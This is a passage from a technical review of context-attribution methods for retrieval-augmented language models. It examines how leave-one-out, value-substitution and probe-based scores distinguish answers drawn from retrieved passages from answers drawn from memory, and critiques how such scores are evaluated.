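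Memorised answers would mask the held-back segments as much as the trained ones. The two kinds of segment had similar scores on the fine-tuned models, and no threshold separated them better than chance. If learning a segment's content lowered its score, the trained segments should have scored lower than the held-back ones, unless they had started higher.

The researchers used fine-tuning to control at least some of what a model knows, because the developers of these models don't disclose their training data. But a model usually meets a well-known fact many times in pretraining, in different wordings and alongside related facts. Three passes over a small corpus may produce knowledge that is tied to particular phrases, or that a passage in the prompt can override more easily. Trinh and colleagues suggest repeating the work with other fine-tuning methods and settings. The lower scores are consistent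 with the reasoning about removal, but the size of the effect in ordinary models remains unknown.

### Is a low score a mistake?

*ContextCite* holds that a low score is correct. If a model draws a statement from pretraining, the method should not attribute it to any part of the context. Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that users may find this unintuitive when a source plainly supports the statement, but their scores are meant to show whether a source contributed to the statement, not whether it supports it. As with a redundant passage, a score near zero correctly predicts that the model would still give the answer without A.

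Trinh and colleagues hold that a segment's score shouldn't change when the model has the same knowledge in its weights, because the segment still contributes to the answer. This makes sense for someone deciding which passages to keep as evidence. A reader checking the date needs passage A even if the model could have answered without it, and so does an operator who plans to replace the model with a smaller one that has no information about the bridge in its weights.

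The two positions concern different notions of use. *ContextCite* is right about dependence, which is a relation between a passage and a particular model and should change when the model learns the fact. Trinh and colleagues are right that a passage's value as evidence doesn't change, but that value is mostly support, or what the passage would offer a model that didn't know the answer.

The paper defines a segment as necessary if removing it makes the answer wrong. After fine-tuning, Qwen3 8B answers 96.8% of the questions correctly with no context, so hardly any segment could be necessary for it. The paper calculates necessity and sufficiency only on the original model.

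A low score also doesn't show that the answer came from memory. In the value-substitution study by Abbas and colleagues, some claims followed the passages, because the model repeated a false value when the researchers planted one. Yet for 10% to 60% of those claims, depending on the model, it also produced the original value without any passages. Deleting the passages would leave that value unchanged, even though the model gives a different value when the passages are altered.

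An operator can narrow the possibilities by asking the question once with no passages. If the model can't produce the year, memory alone doesn't explain a low score for A, which suggests that A was irrelevant or that another passage states the same fact. If the model does produce the year, A's score doesn't show where the year came from. The check can be wrong, because a background passage that mentions the coast road could help the model recall a date that it wouldn't produce from the question alone. An instruction to answer only from the passages could also make the model refuse when there are none, even if it knows the answer.

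### What RAGONITE's refusals show

Saha Roy and colleagues tried to rule out the possibility that GPT-4o was answering from memory by counting its refusals. It refused to answer 199 of the 600 test questions (33.2%), close to the 39.3% for which the retriever had missed the right page. They concluded from this that GPT-4o followed instructions well and did not use its parametric knowledge.

The percentages correspond to 364 questions with the right page and 236 without it. Even if all 199 refusals fell among the 236, GPT-4o still answered 37 questions for which the retriever had missed the page. The true number may be higher, because every refusal on a question with the right page means one more answer without it. The second row of this table is invented, but its total is the same:

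| Refusals with the right page (of 364) | Refusals without it (of 236) | Total refusals | Answers without the right page |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 199 | 199 | 37 |
| 60 | 139 | 199 | 97 |

The information in those answers may have come from another page, since the collection contains many similar ones, and some of the answers may have been wrong. GPT-4o could also have answered from memory, because the wiki pages are public and may have been in its training data.

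The 364 questions with the right page are no more informative. GPT-4o could check that the evidence covers the question, as instructed, and then give an answer it already knew. Its refusal rate would be the same as if it had read every answer from the page. Matching rates can show that a model refuses about as often as it should, but not where its answers come from. A more direct test would be to ask all 600 questions without the evidence or the instruction to refuse, and count the correct answers.

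### Detecting the source from the model's internal state

Wallat and colleagues suggest that a model answering from memory should cite itself or leave the citation out. That requires a way to detect whether an answer came from the context or from memory. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, claim that a probe can do this. A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input.

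The researchers needed training examples in which the model could get the answer from only one source, either its memory or the passage. They took passages from Wikipedia and used three kinds of prompt to test whether a model could produce a name from each passage without seeing the passage. If any prompt worked, they removed the name from the passage so that the model had to recall it. Otherwise, they left the name in for the model to read. They built roughly 24,000 to 27,000 examples for each of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

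On new examples, the best probes reached a macro-F1 of about 0.96 (a measure of accuracy that weights the two sources equally, where 1 is perfect). Some of this score may come from the text itself, since classifiers that saw only the passages scored 0.65 to 0.68. The examples also differ in that the answer appears in the prompt only when the model has to read it.

Brink and colleagues checked whether the probe relied on such shortcuts. When they paired questions the model could answer from memory with irrelevant passages, the probe classified 92% of the answers as coming from memory. When the irrelevant passage happened to contain the answer's exact words, a simple linear probe was right 72.4% of the time and a more complex one 54.1%, close to guessing. The linear probe evidently detects more than matching words, though they can cause it to make errors.

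Leave-one-out works worst when the model already knows a fact that the passage also gives. In these cases, the linear probe attributed 87.1% of answers to the context. If that is correct, models often take facts from the passage that they could have recalled, and removal scores fail to detect this. But no independent record shows where those answers came from, and the probe's training data had no examples in which both sources were available. The presence of the answer in the passage may also have raised the figure.

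Abbas and colleagues found that signals measured only with the passages present were no better than chance at identifying the source of a claim in five of six models, and worse than chance in the sixth. They argue that once a supporting passage is in the prompt, a remembered claim and one taken from the passage look alike, so examining the model while it answers won't distinguish them. This doesn't directly contradict the probe's high scores, which came from examples with only one source, but it makes it risky to assume the probe would be as accurate when both sources are available.

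The probe also needs access to the model's internals, which rules out most commercial models, and each new model needs its own probe. Brink and colleagues estimate that adding a model takes a few dollars for generating data and up to ten hours on one graphics processor. The method works best on answers built around a clear name and poorly on freer text. It only indicates whether an answer came from the context or from the model's memory, so an operator would still need another method to find which of ten passages supplied the year.

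## Tests of the scores against known or assumed dependence

Brink and colleagues could check their probe's accuracy because they had arranged in advance whether each answer would come from the passage or from memory. Testing a removal score similarly requires a record, independent of the score, of what the answer depended on. Ordinary documents don't provide one, so most studies have used a substitute, such as readers' opinions or the page that contains the answer. Their results are informative only to the extent that the substitute matches what the answer depended on.

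### What readers expected

To test RAG-Ex, Sudhi and colleagues asked users to mark the parts of the prompt that they believed mattered for the answer. They compared these with the parts that the framework scored as important and reported an F1 of 76.9%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of parts scored as important that the user had also marked) and recall (the share of marked parts that the framework also scored as important). If a user marks four sentences and the framework scores five as important, with three in common, precision is 0.60, recall is 0.75 and F1 is 0.67.

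The users could see the text but not what the model did with it, so the 76.9% measures plausibility. A faithful method would score lower whenever the model relied on something no reader expected, which is when a user most needs the explanation. The same problem affects the users' ratings, which were 3.42 for completeness and 3.45 for correctness for RAG-Ex, compared with 3.98 and 4.04 for a method that uses the model's internals.

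Another of their findings, which relies less on opinion, is that models did better on the task when the highest-scoring parts were the question and the part of the context likely to contain the answer. This would be expected if the scores tracked dependence. But easy questions could produce the same pattern, because one obvious answer sentence in the context makes it easier both for the model to answer and for the explanation to identify that sentence.

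### Which page holds the answer

Saha Roy and colleagues tested RAGONITE against the source pages listed in their benchmark. An explanation counts as correct if the highest-scoring evidence comes from the page that contains the answer. They compared removal with a simple method that deletes nothing and ranks evidence by its embedding similarity to the answer. The table shows the accuracies they report and the number of correct explanations each one implies.

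| Questions | Plain similarity | Removal | Removal with clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 364 | 0.772 (281) | 0.791 (288) | 0.799 (291) |
| 192 in English | 0.807 (155) | 0.765 (147) | 0.786 (151) |
| 172 in German | 0.733 (126) | 0.820 (141) | 0.814 (140) |

Removal with clustering beat plain similarity by ten questions. The paper doesn't report how often the two methods disagreed, which is needed to judge whether that difference could be luck. If they disagreed on 50 questions, with removal better on 30 and similarity better on 20, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in five.

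In English, plain similarity was the best of the three methods, so removal's whole advantage comes from the German questions. One likely reason is that the wiki pages are apparently in English. For a German question, plain similarity compares a German answer with English evidence, while removal compares one German answer with another. The result may therefore have more to do with how embeddings work across languages than with dependence.

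The reference is also weak. In the default set-up, the retriever's top-ranked evidence came from the right page for 52.8% of all 600 questions, or about 317. The test uses the 364 questions for which the right page appeared anywhere in the top ten. Always naming the retriever's first item, without reading the answer or deleting anything, would therefore have scored about 317/364, or 0.87, which is higher than all three methods. A method scores well on this test by finding the page that answers the question, which is the retriever's job.

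Saha Roy and colleagues call the page a "proxy for ground truth". They would have preferred to label each piece of evidence, but this was too hard because an answer often draws on facts scattered across a document. With labels only for pages, an irrelevant passage counts as correct if it comes from the right page. An explanation would also be marked wrong if the model took a wrong answer from the wrong page and the explanation correctly named that page.

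Passages that don't contain the answer can determine what the model writes. In *What Would Fix This RAG Failure?*, Du (2026) took 1,190 questions that Qwen3-4B had answered wrongly and deleted the passages that a filter had classified as not supporting the right answer. The model then answered 162 of the questions correctly (13.6%). For example, when asked whether *Docteur Françoise Gailland* or *Golden Legs* came out first, it named the wrong film before the deletion and the right one afterwards. The shorter prompt may account for some of these corrections. In the rest, the wrong answer depended on the deleted passages, which would not appear in any list of supporting evidence.

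### Documents chosen because they contain the answer

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a more demanding test of this kind in *The Laws of Context Allocation*. In each set of documents, they designated exactly two as necessary, each containing a different correct answer, and filled the rest of the prompt with padding. They then checked whether a likelihood-drop score ranked those two above the padding.

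They report the result as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), where 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect. The AUROC is the share of all possible pairs of one designated and one padding document in which the designated document scores higher, with ties counted as half. If two designated documents score 0.9 and 0.2 and two padding documents score 0.3 and 0.1, the designated document scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. The measure needs no cut-off between high and low scores, but it depends on which padding documents are used for comparison.

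The results depended heavily on the choice of padding. When the padding came from unrelated questions, comparing each document with the question gave an AUROC close to 1, while leave-one-out scored 0.829 with 24 documents. When the padding was on the same topic but didn't contain the answer, the comparison with the question did no better than guessing. With three documents, it scored 0.484 using embeddings and 0.444 using keywords. Leave-one-out scored 0.876 with three documents and 0.824 with 24.

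This is good evidence that likelihood-drop scores respond to more than the topic of a passage. Deleting a document also shifts the position of the text after it, but that shift probably doesn't account for the scores. When the researchers replaced a document with neutral text of the same length, the scores changed with the number of documents in nearly the same way.

Even when other documents repeated the answers, leave-one-out's top-ranked documents covered 79.2% of the designated answers, compared with about 65% for a random ranking and 75% for ContextCite. But this measure gives full credit for picking either of two equivalent documents, so it doesn't show whether each copy got a fair score. The random ranking's high coverage also suggests that documents with answers were easy to find.

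This test still judges the scores by whether a document supports an answer. A document counts as necessary if it contains an answer, but nobody showed that the model needed it, and a model that already knew the answer would not have needed it. In one condition, with the model writing freely, up to 37% of passages that contained no answer scored above a threshold that only 5% of unrelated passages had exceeded. Liu and colleagues don't count all of these as errors, because such passages may have shaped the response, as Du's experiment shows they can.

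### Judging removal by more removal

Many studies test a ranking with further deletions instead of labels, which makes the test partly circular. For example, *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) presents a method for closed models and evaluates its rankings with two measures. The first is the fall in the original response's log-probability after deletion. The second is the BERTScore between the original response and a new one generated after deletion, where a lower score counts as a more accurate attribution. This second measure is a text-change score, so using it to evaluate a text-change method would test the method with the same kind of score it uses to rank passages.

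Suppose passages A and C both give 1931 as the year the Ostrey Bridge opened, and a tourist leaflet affects only the choice of verb. These text-change scores are invented:

| Deleted | Change in the text |
|---|---|
| A | 0.02 |
| C | 0.02 |
| Leaflet | 0.10 |
| Leaflet and A | 0.11 |
| A and C | 0.60 |

Leave-one-out ranks the leaflet first because deleting it produces a change of 0.10, the largest from any single deletion. A test that deletes the top-ranked passage repeats this measurement, so the ranking is certain to pass.

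Deleting the top two passages is a fairer test. It removes the leaflet and one of the others, which gives a change of 0.11. A method that picked A and C would do much better. This is why the top-$k$ drop becomes more informative as $k$ grows, and why the linear datamodeling score, which checks predictions for random sets of deletions, can reveal interactions between passages. Generating more answers also helps, because it will usually lower the score of a passage that came first only because one new answer happened to differ.

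Other errors remain after any number of deletions. If the similarity measure treats a new verb as a bigger change than a new year, it will do so in the test as well. If deleting a background passage makes the model refuse, the model will refuse again in the test, and the refusal will count in the ranking's favour. If the model remembers the year, deleting A and C together still doesn't change the answer, so a test based on removal can't show that the model had read the year in A.

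Using a different measure for the test removes some of the overlap. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* uses an entailment model to check whether the newly generated text still supports the sentence being explained, so rewording alone should no longer count. The test also runs with only the selected sentences in the prompt, to see whether they are enough. Both steps make the test stricter, but it still measures how the output behaves when parts of the prompt are missing.

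### Replacing a value in every passage

Abbas and colleagues altered the passages instead of deleting them. Their value-substitution test replaced one value with another in every passage, for example 1931 with 1955, to see whether the model's new answer followed the passages or its memory. They discarded a case if the new answer gave neither value, and usually if it gave both. They also excluded any value that appeared in the question, because they couldn't edit the question.

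Like the fine-tuning experiment in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, this test creates labels without asking anyone what the model relied on. It is also the most direct published test of removal scores against such labels. The researchers tested five sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 800 questions from ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, with five retrieved passages per question. All the models used greedy decoding.

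When asked for the release date of the first iPhone, Qwen2.5-7B followed the altered passages and wrote "June 29, 1967". When asked about the Seljuk Empire, it gave the true starting date of 1037 and cited two altered passages that gave 1866. The four larger models included a citation for between 89% and 100% of their claims from memory, about the same share as for their claims from the passages.

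The first version of the labels had serious errors. Human readers who checked 97 cases without seeing the automatic label disagreed with it on 18. In 15 of these, the researchers had replaced the value in the body of the passage but not in its title. For example, if a passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" now gave the year as 2029, 2016 still appeared in the title, but the procedure recorded an answer of 2016 as memory. Depending on the condition, the true value was still visible in a title or the question in 31% to 95% of the cases first labelled as memory. Correcting this lowered the rate of claims attributed to memory from 18.7% to 8.2% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 22.3% to 15.7% for Llama.

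After the correction, three annotators judged 120 cases from the 14-billion-parameter model. Their majority vote agreed with the automatic label in 82.8% of the cases that had one, while pairs of annotators agreed in 75% to 81% of cases. In 18 of the 20 remaining disagreements, the procedure attributed the answer to the passages and the annotators attributed it to memory. In most of those 18, the model had given the false value and objected to it. For example, when asked for the year the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired, it gave the planted year, 2029, and added that the dates seemed unusually high.

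The largest Qwen model did this in about a quarter of its cases, and the smaller ones almost never did. The researchers count such answers as following the passages because they state the planted value. Without these answers, the largest model's rate of claims from memory would be 20.0% instead of 13.3%.

The rates also depend on how far the new value is from the old one. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate was 4.6% when a date moved by 2 to 5 years, 8.2% at the default of 18 to 40 years, and 16.3% at 120 to 200 years. A model that rejects an absurd date may be using good judgement and may still have relied on the passages when they were correct. Abbas and colleagues accept that the label partly measures resistance to contradicting evidence.

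### How well the scores recovered the source

The researchers then tested whether ten scores, calculated for the original claims, could separate the two groups. For leave-one-out, the claim with the smaller drop in likelihood counts as more likely to come from memory. Another score, the contrast at the value, compares the model's uncertainty at that one token with all the passages and with none.

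| Model | Claims from memory | Contrast at the value | Whole sentence, with and without passages | Leave-one-out, largest drop | Entailment by a passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6 of 498 | 0.877 | 0.698 | 0.667 | 0.553 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27 of 417 | 0.833 | 0.725 | 0.640 | 0.452 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38 of 456 | 0.802 | 0.669 | 0.557 | 0.505 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35 of 426 | 0.779 | 0.596 | 0.541 | 0.526 |
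| Qwen2.5-14B | 56 of 420 | 0.743 | 0.683 | 0.656 | 0.506 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70 of 446 | 0.697 | 0.643 | 0.616 | 0.540 |

For leave-one-out, summing the drops for all passages instead of taking the largest made almost no difference. Checking whether any passage entailed the claim was no better than guessing, which is a reason for caution about every test that uses support as the ground truth.

Abbas and colleagues attribute the weak result for deletion to the fact that it removes support for every value the passage could have suggested, without forcing the model to choose between values. If other passages or the model's memory still supply 1931, the drop is small regardless of where the model got the year. Replacing 1931 with 1955 makes the passage conflict with those other sources, so the answer shows which one the model followed.

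Even their best signal has a similar problem. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the value without passages for 220 of its claims. By the substitution test, only 29 of these came from memory, and for the other 191 the model followed the altered passages. The AUROC of the contrast was 0.651 among the 220 claims and 0.812 among the claims that the model could not produce without passages. The researchers conclude that the signal measures what the model could produce from memory rather than what it used.

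In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) compare a model's internal activity with and without the context. They detect signs that the model was trained on the material, and they say monitoring the output misses these signs. Their method has a similar limit, in that they don't claim it shows which source a particular answer used.

The average AUROC of 0.79 for the contrast at the value isn't enough for a usable warning system either, because few claims come from memory. Abbas and colleagues calculated that if a false alarm is as bad as a missed case, flagging suspicious claims for the user is worthwhile only when more than half of the flags are right. The highest share they reached with any model was 45%.

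### What the low figures for leave-one-out mean

The test checks whether a claim came from the passages or from memory, while removal scores measure whether the claim depends on a passage being there. The 0.541 result therefore does not prove that the scores are nearly worthless. The figures for Qwen2.5-7B give an idea of how much this difference matters.

Imagine a perfect yes-or-no measure of dependence on the passages as a whole. It marks a claim as independent whenever the model can produce the value without them. According to the counts above, that covers 29 of the 35 claims from memory, but also 191 of the 390 claims from the passages. For a yes-or-no measure, the AUROC is

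$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{29}{35} - \frac{191}{390}\right) \approx 0.67$$

A measure that made no mistakes about dependence would therefore score 0.67 here, though a graded measure could score higher, as the contrast at the value did. Leave-one-out scored lower, at 0.541, probably in part because five passages on one question often repeat the value. But much of the gap between 0.541 and 1 comes from the difference between dependence and provenance, and measuring dependence better would not close that part of the gap.

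The test also does not show how well leave-one-out ranks passages against one another. The results with designated documents are more encouraging on ranking. To test ranking here, the researchers would have to change the value in only one passage.

The samples were also small. The smallest model had only six claims from memory, too few to support any conclusion about it. Even with 35 such claims for Qwen2.5-7B, the 95% interval around ContextCite's AUROC of 0.507 ran from 0.413 to 0.605. The difference between leave-one-out and the contrast at the value was statistically significant in four of the six models. The researchers wrote their own versions of every method they compared except ContextCite, so a published system might do somewhat better.

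The procedure also requires a number that appears in both the answer and the passages, so it does not test names, reasons or explanations. About 70% of ASQA answers had such a number, but only 17% to 22% of the answers in two other question sets did. The researchers discarded another 19% to 24% of cases as undetermined.

None of the models has more than 14 billion parameters, and all date from 2024. Among the Qwen models, the contrast at the value became less accurate with every increase in size. Larger models store more knowledge, so the signal might be even weaker in current commercial systems. Abbas and colleagues could not test this because the method requires probabilities that those systems don't provide.

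### Text-change scores

Every removal score in that comparison uses likelihoods. No published study appears to have tested text-change leave-one-out, the method behind RAG-Ex and RAGONITE, against planted or substituted facts on any model. Researchers have planted or removed information in experiments on newer models, but to study other questions. Jain and Vedam measured whether GPT-5.2 answered correctly, and Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 and other models to name what had influenced them. *Context or Knowledge* (2026) gives Qwen3 models false documents, such as one naming Tokyo as the capital of France, and examines whether the models report that the answer came from the context.

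The nearest thing to a test is an experiment in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*. The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B a list of separate facts about a person and told it to write a biography from those facts alone. For each sentence of the biography, they used approximate string matching to find the facts it repeated. One of the methods they tested deletes random sets of facts and estimates each fact's importance from how much the newly generated text deteriorates. The fact it ranked highest was among the best string matches in 94.4% of cases, compared with 12.8% for leave-one-out with likelihoods.

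This result is weaker evidence for comparing text than it looks, because string matching records which facts a sentence repeats, so the reference again measures support. A method that removes nothing and only tracks the model's attention through its layers scored 99.6%. Such a high score suggests that the test is easy to pass for the wrong reason. For example, most sentences in a biography mention the person's name, so a method that always picked the name might do very well. A method that compares likelihoods might miss the name, because earlier sentences in the biography already supply it. The text-based method also fits a model to many random deletions, so its result may not carry over to removing one passage at a time.

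A proper test would not be hard to build. The operator could invent a bridge, so that the model could not have learned its opening year in training, put the year in one of ten passages, and confirm that changing it there changes the answer. The text-change score should then rank that passage first. Adding a second copy of the year, or using a real bridge whose opening year the model can give without the passages, would show how quickly the ranking fails. The test needs only prompts and replies, so the operator can run it through an ordinary commercial interface.

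### The case against perturbation tests

Herrewijnen and colleagues would object to parts of that design too. In their 2026 position paper, they call tests that alter the input unreliable for language models, which can answer without the deleted words or react to a missing comma. The same prompt can also produce different outputs, so a single run before and after an edit proves little. Unnatural prompts can trigger refusals, and synthetic text may contain patterns that a model exploits.

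Passage removal shares most of these problems, as KGRAG-Ex's broken statements suggest, but the objections only justify asking for better controls, such as a resampling baseline and a run with no passages. Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend accounting for these effects. They also rely on the kind of test they call unreliable when they write that an explanation is not faithful if the prediction survives the removal of the features the explanation names.

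Du provides the best evidence that controls can work. Besides deleting unsupportive passages, Du added missing evidence to prompts, which repaired 197 of 600 wrong answers. Both edits also changed the prompt's length. In a separate sample, adding evidence lengthened it by about 57 tokens on average and deleting passages shortened it by about 451. Du therefore ran sham edits that matched the real ones in length and position but used irrelevant text. The real edits still repaired more answers than the shams, by 22.3 percentage points for adding evidence (95% interval 18.1 to 26.7) and 10.1 points for deleting unsupportive passages (7.7 to 12.6), so the content of the passages mattered.

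These are averages over hundreds of questions, but a user who clicks "Explain" wants to know about one answer. Du repeated the experiment with four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters and recorded which edits repaired each wrong answer. On the questions with missing evidence, pairs of models had the same pattern of repairs in only 54% to 69% of cases. The pattern was also hard to predict without making the edits. A predictor given the question, the complete context and the wrong answer identified it in 63.7% of cases, slightly less than the 64.6% it would have got by always predicting that no edit would help. Despite its faults, deleting the passage and rerunning the same model provides information about that answer that isn't available from reading the prompt.
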